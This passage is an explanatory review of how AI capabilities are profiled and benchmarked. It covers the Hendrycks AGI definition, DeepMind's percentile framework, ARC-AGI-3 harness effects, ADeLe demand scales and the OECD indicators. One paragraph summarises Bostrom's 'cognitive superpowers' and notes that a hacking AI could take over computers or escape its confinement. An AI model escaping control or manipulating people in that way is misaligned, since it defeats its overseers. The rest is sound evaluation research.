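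Choosing the weights to suit a particular purpose answers the objection that they are arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept this answer, because they hold that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. But it doesn't justify a ranking of intelligence in general, because without a particular purpose there is no basis for choosing the weights. Even for a particular purpose, a weighted average may not be suitable, because it lets good programming make up for misread scans. The hospital may prefer to require a minimum in both.

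But the charge is weaker when one system does at least as well as another on every task, because any non-negative weights then put that system first or level. Weights can reverse the order only when two profiles cross, meaning each system does better than the other on some tasks. Models' benchmark scores mostly rise and fall together, so the profiles of an old model and a much newer one seldom cross by much, but a model's profile and a person's cross very often.

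### Jaggedness

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, meaning that a system performs above human level on some tasks and below it on others that look similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed much the same.

Gans, an economist, explains why an average score can mislead users about a jagged system. Picture the system's knowledge as a bridge. The pylons are the questions it can answer, and it covers the spans between them by guessing from the nearest pylons, so long spans sag. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. Someone walking across spends only 20% of the distance on the short spans and 80% on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is

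(2² + 8²) / (2 + 8) = 6.8 metres

A walker who considers any span over 6 metres unsafe should therefore refuse to cross, even though the average span is below that limit. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This makes the bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. In Gans's full model, where pylons stand at random places, the span a walker is on at any point is, on average, twice as long as the bridge's average span.

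The comparison assumes that a benchmark counts every span once, whatever its length. A benchmark made from a random sample of users' real tasks would give 6.8 metres, the same as users experience. Users may also ask mostly about popular subjects, which have the most training text, and so meet long spans less often than the model predicts. Gans's more useful result is about a walker who can see the pylons, and so can cross the short spans and avoid the long ones. A system that isn't worth using blindly can be well worth using when users know its strengths and weaknesses, which a profile is meant to describe.

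### Ten domains at 10% each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues published the best-known profile in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To specify these abilities, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test results. The theory has three levels, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as working memory in the middle and many narrow skills at the bottom.

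Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten domains based on the broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total, so the scores below are out of 10.

| Domain | What a test might ask | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain an economic term | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
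| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text for a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

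Each domain score is the sum of smaller scores. In reasoning, deduction is worth up to 2 points, working out a rule from examples 4, understanding what other people believe 2, planning 1, and adapting when a rule changes without warning 1. GPT-5 lost 2 points on working out rules and 1 on adapting.

Both models scored zero on storing new memories. Developers work around this by giving the model long records of earlier work. They also let it search for documents to reduce its factual errors. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to hide a weakness and can make a system look more general than it is.

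An advantage of the list of domains is that a company can't quietly drop those in which its model did badly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, points out that the ten-domain structure comes from a theory that existed before anyone saw the AI results. Adapting the tests to machines and weighting them still required choices that the theory had not settled in advance.

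The scores are less exact than they look because Hendrycks and colleagues supply task descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions, and leave people to grade a system by hand with the best tests available. Two graders could reach different totals, and the published totals have no margins of error. Hendrycks and colleagues also didn't base the standard on a sample of adults. They say that 100% describes someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. GPT-5's 57% therefore doesn't place it above 57% of adults, or above any known share of them.

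The skills within a domain are also less closely linked in machines than in people. Psychologists group skills into a broad ability because people who are good at one of them tend to be good at the rest. GPT-5's score of 6 for auditory processing consists of full marks for transcribing speech, 2 out of 3 for its own voice, and nothing for hearing rhymes, keeping a rhythm or judging which of two notes is higher. Its score of 3 for speed comes entirely from reading, writing and arithmetic, with zeros on the other seven tests. A domain score of 6 therefore hides much of the unevenness that the profile is supposed to show.

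In August 2026, the copy of *A Definition of AGI* on the project's website still showed only the two original profiles. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Nobody can check how far the score has risen since then without a newer profile.

### One profile, three totals

The equal weights drew criticism at once. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a slow system can still learn, whereas a system that retains nothing can't build on experience, so the two failures shouldn't cost the same. Reynolds proposes weights of the form

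w = λg + (1 − λ)s

Here g is an ability's share of the loadings on the human general factor, and s is a judgement about how much the other abilities depend on that ability. Since nobody knows the right value of λ, Reynolds would vary it between 0.6 and 0.9 and report the range of totals. One illustrative set of weights gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to seeing and hearing, 7% each to storing and retrieving memories, and 6% to speed.

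These weights raise GPT-4's score in the published profiles from 27% to 30% and GPT-5's from 57% to 64%. That is an odd result for a proposal motivated by the concern that equal weights overrate a system without memory. The new weights give storage less than the original 10% because they are based mostly on data from people who can all form memories.

A different way of combining the scores has a much larger effect. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but a plain average doesn't behave like that, since strong parts fully compensate for weak ones. Mathematicians have a family of averages that allow less compensation:

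M = (average of xᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = ½, it gets 49%. As p approaches 0, the result approaches zero if any domain score is zero, as GPT-5's memory score is. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages the results over a range of values of p and gives GPT-5 about 24%, starting from domain scores that total 58% instead of 57%.

GPT-5's total is 57%, 64% or 24%, depending on the rule used to combine almost the same ten scores, and there are reasonable arguments for each. The problem shown by Model X and Model Y also arises with real systems. GPT-5 still scores higher than GPT-4 under every one of these rules, because it did at least as well in all ten domains. The profile supports the claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, but gives almost no support to a statement such as "we are 57% of the way to AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues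 warn that the total could mislead and recommend publishing the profile with it.

### Percentiles for ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a Google DeepMind framework that would supply the missing human sample. The framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

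The two lists of ten overlap only partly. Speed makes up 10% of Hendrycks's total, but DeepMind leaves it out because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Metacognition is on DeepMind's list but has no domain of its own on Hendrycks's. The human theory has about 16 broad abilities by Reynolds's count. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, reduce Hendrycks's ten to two, acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems. Several lists have good support in psychology, but none is established as the right one.

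DeepMind's method has three steps. Evaluators first give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, which they keep private and have an independent party audit. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they work out the system's place among those adults, one faculty at a time:

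percentile = 100 × (people who scored below the system) / (people in the sample)

This method norms results against a sample of people, as an IQ test does, but gives ten ranks instead of one. Both methods fail to distinguish between test-takers who outperform everyone in the sample.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but being above the median on all ten is a harder test than being as able as a typical adult. If scores follow a bell curve and each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, which is about what psychologists find between mental tests, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. Likewise, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would outperform only one person in eleven on all of them. Nearly everyone else would do better than it on some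 faculties and worse on others.

So far, the framework has produced only illustrative profiles, and the three in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said that DeepMind was working with academics to fill them. They also acknowledged that researchers still have to show how a weakness in a faculty affects real work.

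They recommend testing the whole system, including its harness, and accept the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone gives it better software. Tools can also change what a test measures. A system that looks up the date of a battle online shows that it can search, but not how well it remembers history.

### Four axes for people and models

Existing data can also provide the missing human comparison. In September 2026, researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index from one axis to four and fitted AI models together with nine tiers of people, including Average Human, Skilled Generalist, Domain Expert and Committee of Domain Experts.

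They did so because a single axis can't describe both. Most people get nearly everything right on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and do no better than chance on a graduate science exam, while many models do the reverse. If each test-taker has only one ability score, whoever is ahead on one benchmark should be ahead on the other. With four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, the expected score becomes

score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

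where c is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and each a is how much the benchmark depends on that ability. Take a person with 1.5 on puzzles and −1 on science, and a model with −0.5 and 2. On a puzzle benchmark with a loading of 2 on the first ability and a difficulty of 1, the person is expected to get 88% and the model 12%. On a four-option science exam with a loading of 1.5 on the second and a difficulty of 1, the person gets 31% and the model 91%.

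The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depended most purely on each:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles | Probably above Average Human, below the experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, advanced mathematics | Above every tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with Skilled Generalist |
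| Legacy question answering | Older, largely solved question sets | Unknown |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, the best model scored 95%, the experts 81% and the skilled generalists 22%, which is slightly below chance. The researchers think this axis measures breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. People score higher than the models on legacy question-answering benchmarks, but only because nobody had run the best recent models on them.

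All this rests on very little data, with scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker. Repeated runs of the analysis settled on two different sets of axes, and they all agreed only after the researchers added two assumptions. One was that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. The other was that a higher human tier is at least as good as a lower one on every ability, so a Domain Expert can't be worse than a Skilled Generalist at anything.

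The assumption about people is doubtful, because a professor of chemistry may well be worse at visual puzzles than a bright graduate in another field. But it was hard to avoid, because ordinary people had mostly taken the easy benchmarks and experts the hard ones, so the data alone could hardly connect the two sets of results.

Even with both assumptions, the ten runs split into two groups that placed the human tiers differently but fit the scores equally well. In six runs, the best models had probably passed the average person on fluid intelligence, but AI would not pass every human tier on agentic capabilities until mid-2027. In the other four, the best models had not passed the average person on fluid intelligence, but the human tiers for agentic capabilities were so much lower that AI would soon pass them all. More runs wouldn't settle which group is right, but giving the same people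 both easy and hard benchmarks might.

The four-axis model still predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did, which is good evidence that describing people and machines takes more than one axis. It is weaker evidence for these particular four, or for the name "fluid intelligence", which psychologists use for something broader than skill at ARC-AGI's coloured grids.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the need for a date and a harness

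In forecasts that start from 1 September 2026, the researchers expect the best models to reach the Domain Expert tier on fluid intelligence by spring 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and results on another test in the ARC-AGI series showed how quickly a profile can go out of date.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. A perfect score means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

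According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games, and that baseline is the median number of actions taken on each level by those who completed it. It excludes people who gave up on the level, so it is somewhat better than the typical player's performance.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | Standard | 0.51% |
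| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Adapted | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted | 100% |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which also gave Anthropic's Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18%. Anyone filling in a profile that month would have put AI near zero on learning unfamiliar games. By November they would have entered 70 or 100.

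The two harnesses differ in what the model retains as it works. Under the standard one, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it wrote. The adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these settings in July, when they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 38.3%, according to The Decoder. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepted them as fair because any customer can switch them on and OpenAI had not developed them for the test. He asked companies to report their settings and costs.

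The harness can affect both a model's score and how much that score depends on reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. A buyer who saw only the adapted results would conclude that paying for more reasoning barely improves scores.

Which score belongs in the profile depends on the comparison being made. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7% as the result under the benchmark's own terms and criticises OpenAI for declaring an era of AGI based on 99.9%. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapted one seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because someone playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. Hendrycks and colleagues might call the condensed history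 another contortion. The 37-point gap suggests that the standard test measures keeping track of earlier work as well as reasoning, so a low score on it can't be attributed to poor reasoning alone.

Outside teams have gone further with their own harnesses. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 scored 95% on the public games this way, compared with 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the official harness. The team also reran games that went badly and kept the better result, which helped but can hardly explain a difference of 82 points. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56% on a competition's public leaderboard with a freely available model, a single graphics card and no internet access. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather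 than any single component.

A model can get a perfect score on the games and still be jagged. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both the 100% score and users' complaints about the model's faults. ARC Prize had said from the start that a full score would not prove AGI, and it describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed mechanics and definite goals.

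An ability may also fade after the test. Reynolds suggests retesting a profile after a delay or without the usual aids, and calculating

stability = (1 + r) / 2

where r is the correlation between the old ten scores and the new ones. This detects a profile that changes shape, but it misses one that shrinks. If every score fell by half, r would still be 1 and the stability perfect. Anyone using the index should print the two profiles next to it.

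### What a list of human faculties leaves out

The main objection to all these profiles is that a list drawn up for people leaves out abilities that machines have and people lack. Burnell and colleagues cite lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the direct generation of images. They also note that models take in text without seeing it, which no human reader does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point in reverse with the example of a test drawn up by dolphins, which every person would fail because people can't communicate by echolocation.

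A human scale also can't measure progress beyond its top score. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics in 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but it would also score 10. This is a serious fault for assessing risk, because the abilities that most need watching may be the ones that exceed any person's.

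These lists can also omit weaknesses. Psychologists choose tests on which people differ, and they had little reason to check whether an adult answers differently when someone rewords the question. Researchers can adapt the lists to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues allotted 4 points to avoiding made-up facts, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any. DeepMind's framework includes reading raw text and requires an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

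Defenders of human profiles reply that people need a familiar reference point. Most readers know roughly what an adult can remember, plan and calculate. An employer considering giving a job to an AI system wants to compare it with the person who does the job now. These frameworks define AGI as matching people, so testing for it requires a comparison with people. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's vocabulary, such a profile could accurately be described as showing how familiar an intelligence is.

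The reply is a good argument for comparing machines with people, but a weaker one for using a list of human faculties. ARC-AGI-3 compares systems with 500 members of the public, and METR compares them with skilled workers. Neither comparison assumes that machines have a faculty of attention or hearing. Demand scales, which rate what a task requires, can also start from the tasks. A list of faculties also assumes that skills which go together in people go together in machines, and GPT-5's perfect score for transcription and zero for rhymes are evidence against this. A hospital that wants a system to take dictation should look at the score for transcribing speech, with its date and harness, and ignore the 6 out of 10 for auditory processing.

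## Profiles built from the demands of tasks

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* proposes describing an AI by the tasks it does extremely well, because an IQ score, even the 6,455 he jokes about, doesn't show specifically what the AI could do. The book lists six tasks that would matter strategically if a machine excelled at them: improving its own intelligence, planning towards distant goals, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing wealth. Bostrom calls excelling at one of these a cognitive superpower. An AI with the hacking superpower, for example, could take over computers across the internet or escape from the one its makers had confined it to.

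Bostrom's list suits extreme abilities better than ordinary ones. A system either has the hacking superpower or lacks it, although hacking covers everything from guessing a weak password to breaking into a well-defended bank. For the systems people use today, someone has to grade the tasks by difficulty and find the level at which a system starts to fail. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare this to the high jump in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. You can predict what will happen at three metres if you know that an athlete can clear two, but not if you know only that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts, because you don't know how high the bar was.

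### Eighteen demand scales

The best-developed method of this kind is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published the study in 2026. ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales. Each scale has a rubric that describes six levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high demand), and gives three sample questions for each level.

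Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text, modelling other people's minds and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life. The last two, atypicality and volume, measure features that affect a question's difficulty without changing the skill it needs. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or on the internet, from which a model could have memorised the answer. Volume is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer it, much like METR's time horizon.

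Suppose a system gets a simple sum right 95% of the time. If a question contains ten such sums and all ten answers must be right, the system will pass only about 60% of the time. The arithmetic is no harder, so without ADeLe's volume scale these failures would make the system look worse at arithmetic than it is. ADeLe also records how often a guess would fail, which is 75% of the time with four options.

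Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which required 289,944 ratings. One person working at the pace of their human raters would have needed between 2,900 and 5,800 hours, so they had GPT-4o produce the ratings instead. For each rating, GPT-4o received one rubric and one question, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5.

To check these ratings, five of the study's authors rated a sample of 900, with three people rating each, and discussed the cases where they differed by two or more levels. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what evenly distributed random ratings would produce. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two raters who were always exactly one level apart would score 0.83 by the usual formula. It is also unclear whether outsiders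 would understand the rubrics as the authors did.

As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues wanted about one person in ten to be able to solve a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They based the levels on judgement and education statistics rather than on a test of people, so the human population the scales refer to is an imagined one. One of the study's own examples breaks the rule. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Zhou and colleagues suggest that predicting where Sally will look may be a level 4 demand on modelling minds, but most five-year-olds get it right. It therefore seems safer to treat the levels as a rough order of difficulty than as a measure of how few people can solve a question.

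### Where a system starts to fail

To measure a system's ability in natural science, Zhou and colleagues look at its answers at each level of that scale. A physics question may also need difficult mathematics, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show a lack of physics. For level 3, they therefore keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than 3, and they do the same at every level. They then fit the two-parameter item response curve to the results, and the system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Because the difficulties come from the rubric, one system's answers are enough to draw the curve.

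Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions used for that curve. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Testing a hundred new models wouldn't change its ability either, whereas a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can change when other models' results are added.

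The method works less well for the strongest models. ADeLe has few questions at level 5, and the best models in the study still answered many of those correctly. Some models have estimated abilities above 5, higher than the level of any question they faced. Zhou and colleagues force every curve down to zero at level 20, so these estimates depend partly on that assumption. They propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

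They also describe the scales as ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. By this they mean that doubling the level halves the logarithm of the odds of success. But in the curve they fit, each extra level subtracts the same amount from the log odds. With an ability of 4 and a slope of 1, the log odds are 2 at level 2 and 0, not 1, at level 4.

A system's 18 abilities together make up its profile. Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the strongest. Larger models had more knowledge, though the largest model in a family gained little over the second largest. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic, arithmetic, picking out relevant information and modelling minds. The result about modelling minds is based on only about 300 questions.

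### Two systems with the same average

An invented example shows what a profile adds to an average. Suppose system A has an ability of 5 in knowledge of building and 3 in arithmetic, while system B has 3 and 5. All the curves have a slope of 2. A benchmark has equal numbers of building and arithmetic questions, all at level 4. A gets 88% of the building questions and 12% of the arithmetic questions right. B does the reverse, so both average 50%.

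A builder's merchant wants a system to work out how many bricks and bags of cement customers need. The job demands level 1 knowledge of building and level 3 arithmetic.

| | Knowledge (level 1) | Arithmetic (level 3) | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99.97% | 50% | 50% |
| System B | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The last column assumes that the two parts succeed or fail independently. Only B can do the job. A's ability in arithmetic equals the level the job demands, so it gets half the orders wrong. Anyone using such a profile should look for abilities well above the demands. A's great knowledge of building doesn't help, because it can't make up for bad arithmetic in this job.

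### Predicting success on new tasks

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to estimate the model's chance of answering new questions correctly. The program was trained on the demand ratings of questions and on whether the model had answered them correctly. The researchers compared it with two other predictors. One was a small Llama language model trained on the full text of the questions, and the other used an average of numerical codes for the words in each question.

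The figures below are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones. Each figure is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that a model got right than to one that it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
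| Tasks not seen in training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks not seen in training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on nineteen numbers per question were as good as those based on the full text for familiar tasks, and better for unfamiliar ones. Training on the numbers took four seconds on a laptop chip, while training Llama on the full text took about 300 hours on a graphics card. On unseen benchmarks, the probabilities predicted from the numbers differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for Llama.

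But the demand ratings' advantage over the trained Llama in telling successes from failures nearly disappeared for some of the models most like today's. On unseen benchmarks, predictions from the demand ratings scored 0.83 for GPT-4o, against 0.74 for the trained Llama. For the reasoning model o1, the scores were 0.71 and 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of very hard questions, which is plausible and could be tested with new questions.

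Good predictions show that the ratings contain real information about what makes questions hard for a model, but not that each scale measures the ability it is named after. Six of the scales predicted almost as well as all of them. In a 2026 note recommending ADeLe, the ADeLe Team concede that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as someone then builds predictive models and selects the useful ones. *Scales++*, a 2025 method for making evaluation cheaper, uses 16 of ADeLe's scales to choose a small subset of benchmark questions.

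### What existing benchmarks measure

Researchers can also use the ratings to check a benchmark before testing any model on it. A good test of logic needs questions at many levels of logical demand, to show where a system starts to fail, and those questions should demand little besides logic. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks lack one of these properties. A civil service exam that supposedly measures logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Three tests of reasoning about time had such a narrow range of demands that they could hardly distinguish a good system from a very good one.

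The ADeLe Team later gave 14 of the benchmarks a validity score. The score is the number of abilities that a benchmark is both claimed and found to measure, divided by the number that it is claimed or found to measure. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%. MMLU-Pro, a popular test of knowledge and reasoning, scored 17%, or one ability in six. Nine of the 14 scored 0%, including the American law school admission test.

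This is a strict standard for a test. A score of 0% needn't mean that the law school test requires no logic, since a test whose questions all need about the same amount of logic would also fail it. And a mathematics problem written in words inevitably also tests reading. Still, the scores give good reason not to assume that a benchmark measures only what it is named for. Someone who averages several "reasoning" benchmarks may be averaging reading, general knowledge and the ability to handle long questions.

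### Matching AI systems to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues used the same approach to ask which AI systems suit which kinds of work. They wrote new rubrics for 18 capabilities that nearly all adults share, such as planning, working memory and reading emotions. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each use them to rate more than 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks.

The two models' ratings barely correlated (0.09 or less) on attention and on remembering to do something later, so Prunty and colleagues dropped both capabilities. For the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. ADeLe's scale for attention had passed its own check with an agreement of 0.86, but the two studies used different rubrics and different statistics. The choice of statistic matters because two raters who put nearly everything at level 1 or 2 will seldom be far apart, even if they disagree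 completely about which questions need more attention.

The remaining capabilities weren't independent either. Questions that demand a lot of one tend to demand a lot of several others, which makes it hard to tell which one a system lacks. Prunty and colleagues merged the 16 into eight groups for this reason. ADeLe has the same problem, because its demand for forming new concepts correlates at more than 0.8 with two other demands. Zhou and colleagues reply that such scales can still be distinct, because someone could write a question that demands a lot of one and little of the other. That is a fair defence of the concepts, but it doesn't help separate the abilities until enough of those questions exist.

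When a question makes several demands, predicting whether a system will succeed requires a rule for combining them. Suppose a system's language ability is 3 units above what a question demands, and its planning ability is 1 unit below. If strengths make up for weaknesses, the average margin is 1 and the chance of success is σ(1), or 73%. If only the smallest margin counts, the chance is σ(−1), or 27%. Prunty and colleagues use a formula in between, which gives about 42%. They chose it because it best recovered the known profiles of 20 simulated systems. But they had generated the simulated answers with the same formula, so this doesn't show that real systems combine their abilities that way.

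The full formula also adds a constant. If every ability goes up by 1 and the constant goes down by 1, all the predictions stay the same. One system's answers are therefore enough to estimate the differences between its abilities, but not their overall level. In the simulations, the estimated overall levels correlated with the true ones at only 0.12 when each system had its own constant, and at 0.98 when all the systems shared one. The method needs no norm group, but comparing overall capability with this version requires data from several systems and the assumption that they share a constant.

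Prunty and colleagues profiled six models from Google and OpenAI. All six scored high on factual memory, language and social understanding, and low on planning, using objects and keeping track of things out of sight. The researchers don't assume that level 4 on one scale is as demanding as level 4 on another, so comparing scores across scales is less reliable than comparing models on the same scale. On planning, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best model scored 2.37.

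### What workers think a job requires

To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in fields from warehousing to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their work, then designed an imaginary "robot helper" for each activity by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and practical know-how got the most points for nearly every activity.

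Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable model for all 18 activities, and the order of the others hardly changed from one activity to the next. The main exceptions were social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini did relatively well. So the profiles added little to a simple ranking for choosing among these six models. This may be partly because the activities were so broad. The two most important overall were "problem solving" and "decision making", which can involve almost anything.

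The survey also measured how important a capability is to a job, not how much of it the job demands. Language is important both for writing labels and for negotiating a treaty, but the treaty demands more of it. In the invented example, the merchant could have learned from a survey that arithmetic matters, but not that system A's arithmetic is inadequate. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as a way to choose what to try out first. They would prefer to rate real workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the benchmark questions, but few organisations have suitable collections of tasks.

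Better ratings would still describe what a task demands of a person. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and practised routines, while a model may write the same program by matching patterns it has seen. Reading a clock face would get a low rating on any scale based on how many people can do it, but GPT-5.5 failed half the time. Prunty and colleagues conclude that this problem can't be solved within the framework, and that someone has to compare its predictions with how systems perform in real jobs.

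Some of what matters in a job isn't a capability at all, and both teams suggest adding scales for propensities such as risk tolerance.

### Five levels for policymakers

A minister or school inspector is unlikely to read 18 success curves. In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a simpler set of scales in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. The scales cover nine domains, each with five levels that range from what AI has long been able to do (level 1) to everything people can do in that domain (level 5). The ratings describe AI as of November 2024.

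| Domain | Level | A system at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Logistics planning software |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Leading language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Leading language models |
| Vision | 3 | Vision systems in advanced driverless cars |
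| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots |

Each level has a description in plain language. For example, a robot at level 2 for manipulation can pick up objects of various shapes in a fairly tidy space when it isn't under time pressure. That description is more useful to most readers than an ability score of 4.3. The scales also cover robots, which ADeLe does not.

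The levels are less exact. Experts assigned them after reviewing benchmarks and examples, which the ADeLe Team consider less robust than calculating them from test results. The metacognition scale is a partial exception, because its two authors rated the demands of benchmark questions and compared them with models' results. Both also worked on ADeLe. The OECD admits that the scales don't match. Fixing AI's tendency to make things up belongs to level 5 on the knowledge scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge already appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale.

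It also admits that the ratings of 2 and 3 are an indirect result of how the scales were built. They place what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so a 3 doesn't mean that AI is halfway to human ability. Very different systems can also get the same rating. GPT-4o and AIBO are both at level 2 for social interaction, GPT-4o because it remembers conversations well and AIBO because it has a body and a basic identity.

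The ratings are two years old and predate the models that have solved open problems in mathematics. The OECD said in a June 2025 post, *From PISA to AI*, that the ratings already needed updating, and promised new scales in early 2026.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) uses the indicators to estimate which occupations AI could affect most. For each occupation, it calculates the gap between the capabilities required and those AI has. The gap is smallest for administrative work and routine information processing, and largest for jobs that need judgement in context, an understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that any existing system could do the job, because the indicators rate the best AI in each domain separately. To replace a hairdresser, for example, a system would have to combine a language model's conversational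 ability with a robot's manual skills.

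## Personality questionnaires answered by language models

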